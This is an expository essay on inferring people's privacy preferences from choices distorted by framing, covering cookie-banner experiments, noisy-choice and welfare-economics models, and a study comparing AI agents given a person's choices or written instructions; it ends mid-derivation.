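In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) studied how people respond to cookie banners, a choice they face many times a week. They recruited people in the United States to install a Chrome extension called Cookie Manager, which displayed its own cookie banners and, where it could, carried out each person's decision on the real website. Of the 1,227 people who began the process, 563 were in the final sample. These participants first visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week while the extension showed them banners from time to time.

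The extension randomly chose one of six designs for each person and website. The neutral design showed "accept all", "reject all" and a settings button together. Other designs put "accept all" or "reject all" at the top, greyed out the alternatives to "accept all", or hid one of the two main options behind the settings button.

With the neutral banner, people accepted all cookies on 65% of the assigned visits and 61% of the ordinary ones, according to the working paper that Lin (2026) issued in January. The other designs had very different effects. Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the study at a Federal Trade Commission conference, summarised the results in a table, from which these changes in percentage points come:

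| Change to the banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide "reject all" behind settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | about 0 |
| Put "accept all" at the top | +3.8 | about 0 | −4.1 |
| Grey out the alternatives | +3.1 | about 0 | −2.0 |

Hiding an option had a larger effect than changing the order or colour. On the assigned visits, hiding "reject all" lowered the rejection rate by about 18 percentage points. Website operators appear to know this, since 78.5% of real cookie banners obstruct a choice in this way, while few rely on order or colour alone.

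The most informative design hid the "accept all" button, which websites have no reason to do. When the extension hid it, acceptances fell by about 45 percentage points, rejections rose by 19 and closed banners rose by 23. A little over 60% of people had accepted on the neutral banner, so around two thirds of acceptances disappeared when accepting took an extra click. Most people who accept cookies evidently do not want them enough to open a menu. An agent that recorded these acceptances as a preference for tracking would perhaps have the direction right but could greatly overestimate the strength.

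Differences in banner design also made people look more selective about websites than they were. In their October 2025 draft, Farronato and colleagues report that 30.8% of participants varied their choices across websites when the banner stayed neutral, compared with 68.9% when the design varied. An agent that ignored the design might attribute all this variation to the websites, and conclude that Ruth trusts her newspaper more than her bank when she chose differently only because the banners differed.

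Some of the variation did reflect the websites. People accepted more often on familiar sites, less often on political and government sites, and much less often on adult sites. In terms of contextual integrity, these are differences in who receives the information and what it reveals, so an agent should learn from them. But people who didn't accept on such sites tended to close the banner, which is hard to interpret, rather than press "reject all".

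During ordinary browsing, closing the banner was the second most common response, after accepting. In the researchers' survey, 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that closing a banner rejects cookies, whereas most American websites treat it as acceptance. One person may therefore close a banner to reject cookies while another closes the same banner to accept them.

### One choice for every website

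To compare ways of asking for consent, Farronato and her colleagues built a model of the decision. Rejecting all cookies has a value of 0, accepting all has a value of θ_acc, and a customised selection has a value of θ_set, where θ_acc and θ_set can each be positive or negative. Reaching an option through the settings menu lowers its value by C_set. In the model, an option's position and colour can affect whether a person picks it, but not how well off it leaves her.

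The model gives closing the banner two values. The researchers predict a person's choice using the value based on what she believes will happen, and calculate her welfare using the value based on what actually happens. For example, a woman who dislikes cookies may close the banner because she thinks this has the same value as rejecting them, which is 0. If the site treats closing as acceptance, she actually gets θ_acc, which is negative for her.

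The model sorts users into three types. "Acceptors" (45%) value accepting highly, "rejectors" (18%) value rejecting highly, and "discerners" (37%) have weaker preferences and are selective about when they share. To convert these values into dollars, the researchers assume that the annoyance of a click is proportional to the time it takes. Opening the settings menu took about four extra seconds per site, and participants visited 53 different sites a week. Using an hourly wage of $42, they estimate the cost at about $2.60 a week.

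Among policies that ask for consent on every site, the best one shows all the options openly and treats closing the banner as acceptance. It is worth about $0.60 a week more per user than the usual American design, and correcting people's beliefs about what closing the banner does adds $0.20. A single choice in the browser, applied to every website, is worth a further $3.70. Even discerners benefit, because a neutral banner takes people about seven seconds, or about six and a half minutes a week if every site has one. Most participants (62.4%) also said they would prefer a browser-level choice.

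The single choice is better mostly because it saves time, so its advantage does not show that one general instruction captures people's wishes better than many specific decisions. A personal agent might save the same time and still decide case by case, by answering banners itself and treating adult sites differently from news sites.

The recommendation to treat a closed banner as acceptance assumes that accepting the neutral banner shows what people want. Jin was surprised that so many people accepted, given the privacy concerns found in surveys, and asked whether they might fear that the website would work badly if they refused. Someone who accepts for that reason wants a working website, and would reject the cookies if she knew that nothing would break. Jin also pointed out that websites could get around a browser-level choice with new pop-ups or by fingerprinting (recognising a device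 from its technical characteristics).

An earlier field study, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), estimated that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if banners followed the EU's principles of data protection by default and separate consent for each purpose. The two studies differ in their websites and participants as well as their banners. Still, a regulator could cite a field experiment to claim that 61% of people want cookies, or that fewer than 0.1% do.

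People who agree to install an extension that records their browsing may also be unusually relaxed about privacy. Lin reports that participants' privacy attitudes in a follow-up survey were similar to those of separate American and European samples. This is only partly reassuring because, as Jin noted, what participants said did not correlate strongly with what they did.

### Avoiding information about privacy

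People sometimes give data away without looking at readily available information. Svirsky (2022), in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, tested whether they do this even when they value privacy enough to pay for it. He recruited online workers for a short survey about their health and finances. They could take it anonymously or log in with Facebook, which would show him their name, profile picture and email address.

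In the first version of the study that Svirsky (2018) circulated, participants in one group said whether they would log in for each payment on a list. About 31% would log in for 50 cents, but 42% refused even for $5, roughly an hour's typical pay on the platform.

Other participants made a single choice. Some saw the privacy terms and chose between a 2-cent bonus with anonymity and a 52-cent bonus with the Facebook login. About 64% of them kept their anonymity, according to the revised paper by Svirsky (2019). The rest saw the same two bonuses with the privacy terms hidden. They knew there was a 50% chance that the larger bonus required the login, and they could click a button to find out instantly and for free. In this group, 58% did not click, and only 40% ended up anonymous.

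This is hard to explain by saying that these people don't value privacy much. About two thirds of the price-list group wanted more than a dollar to log in, yet 60% of the group with hidden terms gave up their anonymity. If the groups were alike, at least a quarter of the people who faced hidden terms gave up something they valued at more than a dollar without checking the terms. For them, skipping the click made sense only if avoiding it was worth more than 25 cents, half the extra bonus.

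Svirsky's explanation is information avoidance. His design follows an experiment on generosity in which most people choose $5 for themselves and $5 for a stranger over $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. When the stranger's payment is hidden but can be revealed with a free click, many take the $6 without looking. In Svirsky's version, people who chose between two sums of money did not avoid the hidden information in the same way, so the effort of clicking is unlikely to be the main reason people don't look. Some participants may still have forgotten about privacy once the words were hidden, which would be inattention rather than avoidance.

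Svirsky happened to run an early round of the experiment just before the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, in which a political consulting firm was found to have harvested data from nearly 90 million Facebook accounts. He repeated it with new participants at the height of the scandal and about forty days later. When the terms were visible, the share choosing anonymity hardly changed, at 67%, 64% and 63%. When they were hidden, it rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 46%. The news seems to have made people more willing to check the terms, without changing how much they would give up for privacy. But each round had different participants, so differences between the groups could have contributed.

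Acquisti and colleagues cite a study by Tsai and others in which shoppers paid moderately more to buy from websites with better privacy protection, but only when the privacy information was prominent. A later European field study also found that people were willing to pay more for privacy. In the DVD experiment, buyers ignored the difference between two shops' data requests, which matches what Tsai and others found when the information was not prominent.

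Other cues affect disclosure without hiding anything. Svirsky recounts experiments, published by John, Acquisti and Loewenstein in 2011, in which people volunteered more sensitive information when the questions were indirect and when the website looked less professional. If people judged the risk carefully, we might expect them to disclose less on an amateurish website, because it is probably less safe. However, a website's appearance is also a clue to who is asking, so it is not purely a frame. Someone might reasonably tell a student doing a project something that she would not tell an insurance company.

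Some presentation effects are also much smaller in one setting than in another. Changing the order of the gift cards moved choices by about 15 points, a result of borderline significance, while changing the order of the buttons on cookie banners moved acceptance by less than 4 points. Showing banners up to every ten minutes rather than every hour did not significantly change what people chose. An agent that assumed every feature of a screen had a large effect would discard choices that were good evidence of what people want.

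### What an agent needs to record about a choice

Ruth's agent may have a log entry that reads "accepted data sharing, sleep tracker". Before learning from it, the agent needs to check what would have happened if she had done nothing, and whether the tracker was already sharing her data when the prompt appeared. The shoppers at the mall all chose between the same two outcomes, and their starting position alone changed the share choosing privacy by a factor of five.

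The agent also needs to record how much effort each option took, including the ones Ruth did not choose. If refusing was much harder than accepting, an acceptance is only weak evidence that she wanted to share, but a refusal would be strong evidence that she did not, because she made the extra effort to refuse. The agent should record order and colour too, since it can easily read them from the screen, but on cookie banners it should correct for them only slightly. When Ruth names a price, the agent should record the range of prices she had just seen.

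Her beliefs are harder to record. The agent can note whether she opened the privacy terms and whether she pressed a button or just closed the window, but it cannot tell from these actions what she thought closing the window would do or how likely she thought a leak was. Cofone attributes the privacy paradox to uncertainty about such risks, so leaving out her beliefs could be a serious omission.

The agent could ask her, but asking about every prompt would bring back the interruptions that a browser-level choice removes. The question would also be another way of presenting the choice, so it could influence her. *Navigating a Changing Privacy Landscape* (Kumar, Miller and Milne, 2026) reports six experiments on requests to provide, keep or delete personal information, and finds that such requests can affect how vulnerable people feel and how much they share afterwards. It would make sense for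 the agent to ask only when her answer could change what it does, as with a closed banner on a health website.

Even with a complete record, the agent would not know what Ruth would have chosen on a different screen. To estimate that from her choices, it would have to make assumptions about how people err. Real websites provide little of the variation that would help, because most make refusing harder than accepting and almost none do the reverse. The agent could get fairer evidence by replacing the website's banner with its own, as Cookie Manager did, and making every option equally easy to reach. It would still have to put one option first and decide what happens if Ruth closes the banner. It could vary the order from one website to the next and state on the banner what closing it does.

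## What can be inferred from choices that contain errors

Ruth's agent can record what she accepted and what each screen looked like. It also needs a model of how she makes mistakes to infer what she wants from those choices. In the usual model, mistakes are random, and people make minor ones more often than serious ones.

### The noisy-choice formula

Suppose a person picks one option from a set C, and u(c) is how much she values option c. In the standard model, the probability that she picks c is

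$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, u(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, u(c'))}.$$

β measures how reliably she picks what she values. It is unrelated to the earlier β(x), which stood for the pull of a default. When β is zero she chooses at random, when it is very large she nearly always takes the best option, and when it is negative she tends to take the worst. With two options and β = 1, she picks the better one 88% of the time if it is better by 2 units, but only 55% of the time if the difference is 0.2.

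*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula by describing a person who settles for good enough options, so that her choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. The formula describes the one with the greatest entropy, which requires the fewest assumptions about her errors beyond their average shortfall.

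That is sensible for someone who knows nothing else about the errors, but the experiments on presentation show that errors often lean in one direction. In the mall experiment, shoppers started with either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card linked to their names, and could swap. Anonymity cost $2, so the formula gives

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{anonymous})}{P(\text{identified})} = \beta\,(a - 2),$$

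where a is the value of anonymity in dollars. Of the shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it. With β = 1, a learner that saw only this group would put a at $2.08. Of those who started with the $12 card, 9.7% swapped it, and a learner that saw only them would put a at minus $0.23, as if shoppers would pay to have their purchases tracked. Setting β to 2 changes the answers to $2.04 and $0.88, but no value of β makes them equal. The formula has no term for the starting card, so the learner has to attribute its effect to what shoppers want.

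More data of the same kind would not help, because another million shoppers who started with the $12 card would only make the learner more confident in an answer that the other group's choices contradict. An agent that learned from ordinary cookie banners would have the same problem.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

A learner cannot work out both a person's preferences and her errors from the data without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

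Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. Her reward function, R, gives the value to her of each action in each situation. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, π, a complete list of what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her skill and biases. The learner looks for a planner and a reward function that would together produce her policy, so that p(R) = π. To make this task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the policy perfectly.

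Even then, any reward function R fits, because it can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Suppose Ruth accepts every prompt. She may want to share her data and be good at getting what she wants, she may want privacy and always do the opposite of what she wants, or she may not care and accept by reflex. All three explanations predict the same clicks, including future ones, so watching her for longer cannot decide between them. The noisy-choice formula has a small version of the same problem. It depends only on the product of β and u, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged.

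Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not solve this problem, even though most people would dismiss the last two explanations as far-fetched. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One short explanation combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that outputs π. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Both take little more code than π itself, and no explanation that reproduces π can be much shorter than π.

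A sensible account of a person has to be longer. It has to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what Ruth will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. We can reverse the signs of both the reward function and the planner in any such account by adding only a few characters to the program. A learner that selects short programs therefore barely favours what Ruth wants over its exact opposite.

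Armstrong and Mindermann cannot prove that sensible accounts are longer, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They offer it as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures. Their results on short explanations assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The sign reversal is still a serious problem without the conjecture. A learner that cannot rule out any reward function cannot act safely, because for any course of action, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

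### Adding assumptions or other data

Every day, people infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that we must share assumptions we did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a learner with a few of them could infer the rest from data.

Some researchers assume a particular bias. Evans and colleagues, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, infer people's preferences together with biases such as overvaluing immediate rewards. Others start with a planner close to the noisy-choice formula and adjust it to fit behaviour, or train it on tasks in which they already know what the person is trying to achieve. The mall experiment contains a task of this kind. When the anonymous card was also worth more, 4.3% of shoppers still chose the other one. This gives a rough rate of carelessness, which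 is too low to produce the 42-point gap between the groups that started with different cards.

Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he has been betting confidently, and she calls. If she wants his money, she calls because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter him by losing, she calls because she has judged from his confidence that he will probably win. Someone who could read her reasoning could therefore tell which she wanted. Reading a human's reasoning, however, requires another assumption, about what the activity in her brain represents.

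The result also applies to what Ruth says when asked, because words are behaviour too. A learner could suppose that she always says the opposite of what she means. To use her instruction as evidence, the agent has to assume that she is roughly sincere. That seems safe, but assuming that her words are accurate would be less safe. Armstrong and Mindermann reject people's assessments of their own rationality as a complete solution because these assessments also change, for instance with the order of the questions.

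### Counting only choices that no frame reverses

Behavioural welfare economics is the study of what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that needs no theory of errors. They describe each decision by the options available and an "ancillary condition", their term for a frame. Option x is unambiguously better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. If she chooses x in some frames and y in others, the rule does not rank them.

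Bernheim and Rangel prove that these verdicts never form a loop in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. They also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person makes. But the rule can leave many options unranked. In one of their examples, a man picks strawberry jam when it is offered with any one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavours. The rule allows us to say either that taking nothing is best for him, since he chose it, or that strawberry is best, since he chose it when the decision was manageable.

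An analyst can reach more verdicts by first discarding choices made in confusing or manipulative situations. In Ruth's case, the analyst might ignore her choices at every prompt with a hidden refusal button. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, but they want the analyst to state the reasons openly and base them on objective criteria where possible. Otherwise the analyst could discard any choices they disliked.

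### What the gift cards can tell us

To apply the rule, we need to know what each person would choose in every frame, but each shopper at the mall chose only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate the shares of people who would choose consistently, even when we can't tell who they are.

The method assumes that the frame does not change what people want and that people are assigned to frames at random, as they were at the mall. It also assumes that people who would choose the same option in both frames prefer that option, and that nobody would choose against the frame under both frames, which here would mean swapping whichever card they started with.

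Now consider a shopper who started with the $12 card and swapped it for the anonymous one. Since nobody swaps regardless of which card she holds, this shopper would also have kept the anonymous card if she had started with it. So 9.7% of shoppers always choose anonymity. By the same reasoning, the 47.9% who gave up the anonymous card would always choose the $12 one. The remaining 42.4% keep whatever they are given. Among the consistent choosers, the share who prefer anonymity is

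$$\frac{9.7}{9.7 + 47.9} \approx 17\%.$$

With so few shoppers, sampling error adds about 11 percentage points in either direction. For shoppers as a whole, the method gives only a range: the share who prefer anonymity is between 9.7%, if all the frame-followers really prefer the $12 card, and 52.1%, if they all prefer the anonymous card.

A logit model, which is the noisy-choice formula applied to two options, gives a single figure. Let v be the average shopper's preference for the anonymous card and k the pull of the card she starts with. If the pull is equally strong in both directions, then

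$$v + k = \ln\frac{52.1}{47.9} \approx 0.08, \qquad v - k = \ln\frac{9.7}{90.3} \approx -2.23.$$

This gives v ≈ −1.07 and k ≈ 1.16. With the pull removed, the probability of choosing anonymity is 1/(1 + e^{1.07}), or about 25%.

The noise behind the 25% could be differences in taste or error, and the shares would be the same in both cases. If it reflects differences in taste, a quarter of shoppers prefer anonymity. If it is error and all shoppers have the same taste, they all prefer the $12 card, because v is negative, and a quarter of them would choose wrongly even without a starting card.

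| Assumption | Share who prefer anonymity |
|---|---|
| Choices show preferences at face value | 52.1% or 9.7%, depending on the starting card |
| Nobody chooses against the frame | 17% of consistent choosers; 9.7% to 52.1% of all |
| In addition, frame-followers have the same tastes as consistent choosers | 17% of all |
| Some people may choose against the frame | 0% to 17% of consistent choosers; 0% to 61.8% of all |
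| Logit, equal pull both ways, noise is taste | 25% of all |
| Logit, equal pull both ways, noise is error | 0% of all |

If nobody chooses against the frame, the remaining disagreement is only about the 42.4% who follow it. Reaching 17% overall requires assuming that 17% of them prefer anonymity, and reaching 25% overall requires assuming that about 37% do. In the taste version of the logit model, the people who follow the frame are those with weak preferences, so they divide more evenly than people with strong views.

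The shoppers who started with neither card provide a rough check on the logit model, which predicts that 25% of them will choose anonymity; 35.7% did. The gap could be chance in groups of this size, or holding the $12 card may make people more reluctant to give up money than holding the anonymous card makes them reluctant to give up privacy.

Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large American firm that changed its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment among new employees was 49.1% under the old default and 85.9% under the new one, and 77.7% of the consistent choosers preferred to enrol. Groups of employees that chose more consistently were also keener on enrolling, which suggests that those who followed the default were less keen. After adjusting for age, sex, race and pay, Goldin and Reck estimate that 70.9% of those who followed the default preferred to enrol. If people follow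 a default mainly when they have little at stake, this estimate falls to 56.1%. For all employees, the two estimates are 75.0% and 69.2%, a majority in both cases. The gift-card results are less certain, because a larger share of shoppers followed the frame and the range for the whole population just includes a majority.

Researchers can learn about frame-followers by making the choice easier. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for data sharing. At first, 40% of customers share when they have to opt in and 65% share when they have to opt out. Simpler controls change these figures to 45% and 50%. Consistent choosers grow from 75% to 95% of all customers, and consistent sharers grow from 40% to 45%. So of the 20% who became consistent, only a quarter want to share, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start.

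A personal agent could use this method on its own banner by simplifying the controls and watching which of Ruth's choices stop depending on the default. Unlike the mall researchers, it can observe the same person in several frames, although seeing one frame may affect how she responds to the next. However, the method cannot detect a mistake she makes in every frame. If Ruth wrongly believes that a privacy policy prevents a company from sharing her data, she may accept under both defaults, and the agent would count her as consistently preferring to share.

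### Whether there is a preference beneath the errors

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to economists treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and inferring people's underlying preferences from what they would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach relies on an implausible picture of the mind, in which a perfectly rational agent with stable preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

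The gift cards show why the objection is strong. A shopper who keeps whichever card she is handed has made no obvious error of reasoning. She knows that one card is worth $2 more and that the other is anonymous, but she can't work out by logic how much anonymity is worth. The starting card influenced her, but she may have had no other preference for it to distort. If many shoppers have no such preference, the range from 9.7% to 52.1% does not measure our uncertainty about what they prefer, because there is no fact about which card they prefer. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this position and say that anyone who holds it should stop the analysis at the consistent choosers.

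One reply is to keep the idea of a mistake without assuming an inner rational agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, reasoning in the right way) from structural rationality (roughly, having attitudes that fit together), and defends reconstructing preferences in terms of structural rationality. We can say that Ruth's attitudes clash, and ask what would make them coherent, without supposing that a rational Ruth inside her already knows the answer. This works well when her other attitudes favour one side, as when she accepts the pharmacy's prompt but wants her prescriptions kept from marketers. It doesn't help much with a shopper who has no other attitudes relevant to a $2 difference.

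Bernheim and Rangel avoid the objection in another way, by suggesting that choices should guide us because they are choices, whether or not they reveal anything underneath. Their rule does not assume an inner agent, but it also does not settle what is best for people whose choices depend on how the options are framed. In a further exchange, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that one of their critics, Daniel Hausman, does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

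A real preference can also depend on context, as contextual integrity allows when the recipient of the data changes. The difficulty arises when a person's choice changes with the context even though nothing she cares about has changed. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts theories of welfare by which of two axioms they use to infer what is good for a person from her behaviour. One is that the preferences that matter for her welfare do not depend on context, and the other is consumer sovereignty, roughly the principle that people are the judges of their own good. It is hard to keep both axioms for a frame-follower, because if each of her choices is authoritative, what is good for her changes with the card she is handed.

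The objection matters most to an agent when Ruth's choices change with the screen. In that case, the agent should not report a precise estimate of what she "really" wants, because the precision would come from the model. When she chooses the same way on every screen, the agent's conclusions depend much less on whether the objection is right.

### Impulse and reflection

Errors can also come from a conflict within the person. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

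In their model, a user scrolls through a series of posts or videos. An impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2" share control. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides. After each item there is a probability 1 − q that system 2 has had enough, and anything further is worth nothing to it. Suppose that an item is worth v on average while system 2 still wants more, and that every item costs 1 in time. If visiting is worthwhile at all, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) wanted items on average, followed by p/(1 − p) unwanted ones. The visit is then worth

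$$\frac{v - 1}{1 - q} - \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

The following figures are invented and set v at 2.

| Pull on system 1 (p) | Wanted items | Total items | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 19 | 17 |

If visits to a platform lengthen from 11 items to 19, its content may have become better or merely harder to leave. The visits are equally long either way, but the user gains far more if the content improved. If the platform then raises p from 0.9 to 0.92, the average visit would be worth about −1.5. System 2, which decides whether to visit, anticipates this, so the user quits altogether and engagement, which had been rising, drops to zero.

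Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make the user happy, so the harm comes entirely from a mistaken inference. They also stress that appealing to system 1 is not always bad. For example, a host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad. In their model, system 2 decides whether to come back, so that decision is better evidence of what the user wants than the length of a visit. Similarly, Ruth's agent can probably learn more from her decision to open a settings page than from her tap on a prompt that interrupted her run.

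Kleinberg and colleagues' model also needs a normative assumption, which is that system 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences. Bernheim and Rangel are more cautious. They argue that choices alone cannot settle whether to trust a choice made in advance or one made in the moment. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation is absent, and others would trust the later one because the person can then properly appreciate the reward.

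### The burden of steering an algorithm

A user who knows that an algorithm is learning from her impulses could change her behaviour to correct it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. In the paper's model, the user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, her impulsive system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm tries to maximise total engagement.

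One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. She listens longer when the singer comes on, so the algorithm keeps playing the singer. To change this she has to refuse songs that she would have enjoyed somewhat. Let r(b) be the value to her of calm music and r(a) the lower value of the singer's. When other users' behaviour has made the singer the algorithm's firm favourite, she refuses only if

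$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)},$$

where γ is the weight she gives to the next interaction relative to the present one. The left-hand side is her effective horizon, or roughly how many interactions ahead she plans.

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she loses 8 now by refusing the singer and gains 2 each time afterwards, so refusing is worthwhile only if her horizon exceeds 5 interactions. If the singer is worth 9, her horizon has to exceed 10. A user with a shorter horizon engages with everything, and the algorithm keeps optimizing for its own goal rather than hers. A user therefore has to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she wants, although she also loses least in that case.

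A button that lets her signal disinterest at a small cost c reduces the burden. The required horizon becomes

$$\frac{r(b) - s\,r(a) + c}{r(b) - r(a)},$$

where s is the time she spends on calm music divided by the time she spends on the singer. If the singer holds her attention twice as long and pressing the button costs 1, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. The button must cost her something, but it lets her say what she wants without giving up every song she half-likes.

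Shirali's algorithm is given a model of how each type of user behaves, and the worked example has only two kinds of content, so the thresholds are illustrations rather than predictions. They are still a reason to give users an easy way to object. A user who has to skip songs or refuse useful services to correct her agent may reasonably decide not to bother, and the agent would then treat her silence as approval.

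### Combining words, choices and corrections

Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction, a choice and a correction as the same kind of evidence. In each case the person picked one thing from a set of things she could have said or done. To interpret signal i, the learner needs the set of alternatives, C_i, and a "grounding" ψ_i that translates each alternative into behaviour by the machine. If r is the value the person places on that behaviour, the probability of seeing signals c₁ to c_n is

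$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i)))}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \exp(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c)))}.$$

This is the noisy-choice formula multiplied over the signals, with a separate β_i for each. The learner then updates its beliefs about r by Bayes' rule.

Even with plain instructions, it matters what else the person could have said. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay still. Similarly, Ruth's agent could obey "keep my health data private" by withholding her records from her own doctor. But she could have said "send nothing to anyone", and her choice of milder words is evidence that she did not want that.

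In an invented example, Ruth's agent initially assigns equal probability to her being relaxed or guarded about health data. If she is relaxed, sharing is better for her than not sharing by 1, and if she is guarded, it is worse by 1. The agent has her instruction, three acceptances and one later correction, in which she tells it to undo a link. Each signal moves the log odds that she is relaxed by its β. If every β is 1, the three acceptances add 3, and the instruction and the correction subtract 1 each. The log odds are then 1, which means a 73% chance that she is relaxed.

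Now suppose the prompts favoured acceptance, and the agent's model of them includes a pull of 2 towards accepting. Each acceptance adds only 0.26, and the chance that she is relaxed falls to 23%. If the agent also doubles the β of the correction, because she made it after seeing what she had shared, the chance falls to 10%.

Lowering the β of the acceptances would also have reduced their influence, but a low β means that Ruth taps more or less at random, so the agent would learn little from a refusal either. A pull towards accepting, by contrast, makes refusals more informative. In this example, a single refusal would subtract 1.74, compared with 1 if the prompt were neutral.

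Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the signals are independent once we know what she wants. Ruth's three acceptances may not be independent. If she misunderstood the word "partners" on all three screens, they all reflect the same mistake, and the agent should count them as one signal. With every β at 1 and no pull, this change alone would reduce 73% to 27%. The formula also gives Ruth a single attitude to health data, but she approved of the running club and regretted the other two, so a real agent would need a separate value for each flow.

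Jeon and colleagues point out that the kind of feedback a person chooses is informative too. If Ruth deletes the sleep tracker when she could have changed a setting, she probably objects to more than the setting. An agent can also use the formula to choose what to ask her, weighing how much it expects to learn from her answer against the time she would spend answering. In simulated navigation tasks, demonstrations of the right behaviour were most useful at first, and comparisons between two options became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

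The hardest part is choosing the weights. An agent can estimate how much a screen's layout influences choices by varying it at random, as the cookie-banner researchers did. It cannot use this method to measure how much more reliable a correction is than a tap, because that would require an independent record of what Ruth wants. Doubling the weight of her correction assumes that her later judgment is closer to her preferences. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse objective than a designer would have specified by hand. If Ruth's regret came from the alarming news story she read that morning, the extra weight would make her agent's estimate worse, and the agent could not detect the error from the five signals because they would be the same either way.

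## Experiments in which AI agents learn from instructions, past choices or personal data

Giving Ruth's correction twice the weight of a tap was a guess. Researchers can test some such guesses by giving AI agents different records of the same person and comparing how the agents act for that person. The results matter to developers because, as the survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes, users' explicit preferences are often highly informative but scarce, so systems frequently rely on preferences inferred from behaviour.

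### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of words and choices. Ellis and Huang recruited adults in the United States online. Participants first chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their earlier choices. Later, they made 13 choices themselves in a new set of lotteries.

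Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each participant, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received her first 13 choices and the other received her written prompt. Each agent then predicted her choices in the new set, and its match rate was the share it predicted correctly. Participants' bonuses depended on a single lottery, chosen either by one of the agents or by the participant herself, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. They did not know that the researchers would compare the agents' predictions with their later choices, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions just to make an agent look accurate.

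The analysis covers 267 people, after Ellis and Huang excluded six who wrote useless prompts and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

| What the agent knew about the participant | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| Her written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The agent that knew nothing about the participant was right 65% of the time, because people often choose alike. Including the participant's 13 choices raised accuracy by nine percentage points, and including the participant's prompt raised it by six. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, was right 75% of the time, so Claude was probably using the choices about as well as an economist would.

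Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they were hard or came from a set designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. Two easy choices were not informative enough, since nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way.

People's prompts seem to have fallen short because they left things out. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. Text can evidently contain the information an agent needs. But Claude's prompts were summaries of the choices, so we can't tell from their success whether participants would have recognised themselves in them.

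The averages also hide large differences between people. The choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and the prompt for 28%, while the two tied for the rest. Choices had the biggest advantage among people who showed a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. (The probabilities come from the experiment, but the sums are invented.) If u is the value she places on a sum of money and getting nothing is worth zero, her two choices imply

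$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25\,u(30) < 0.2\,u(40).$$

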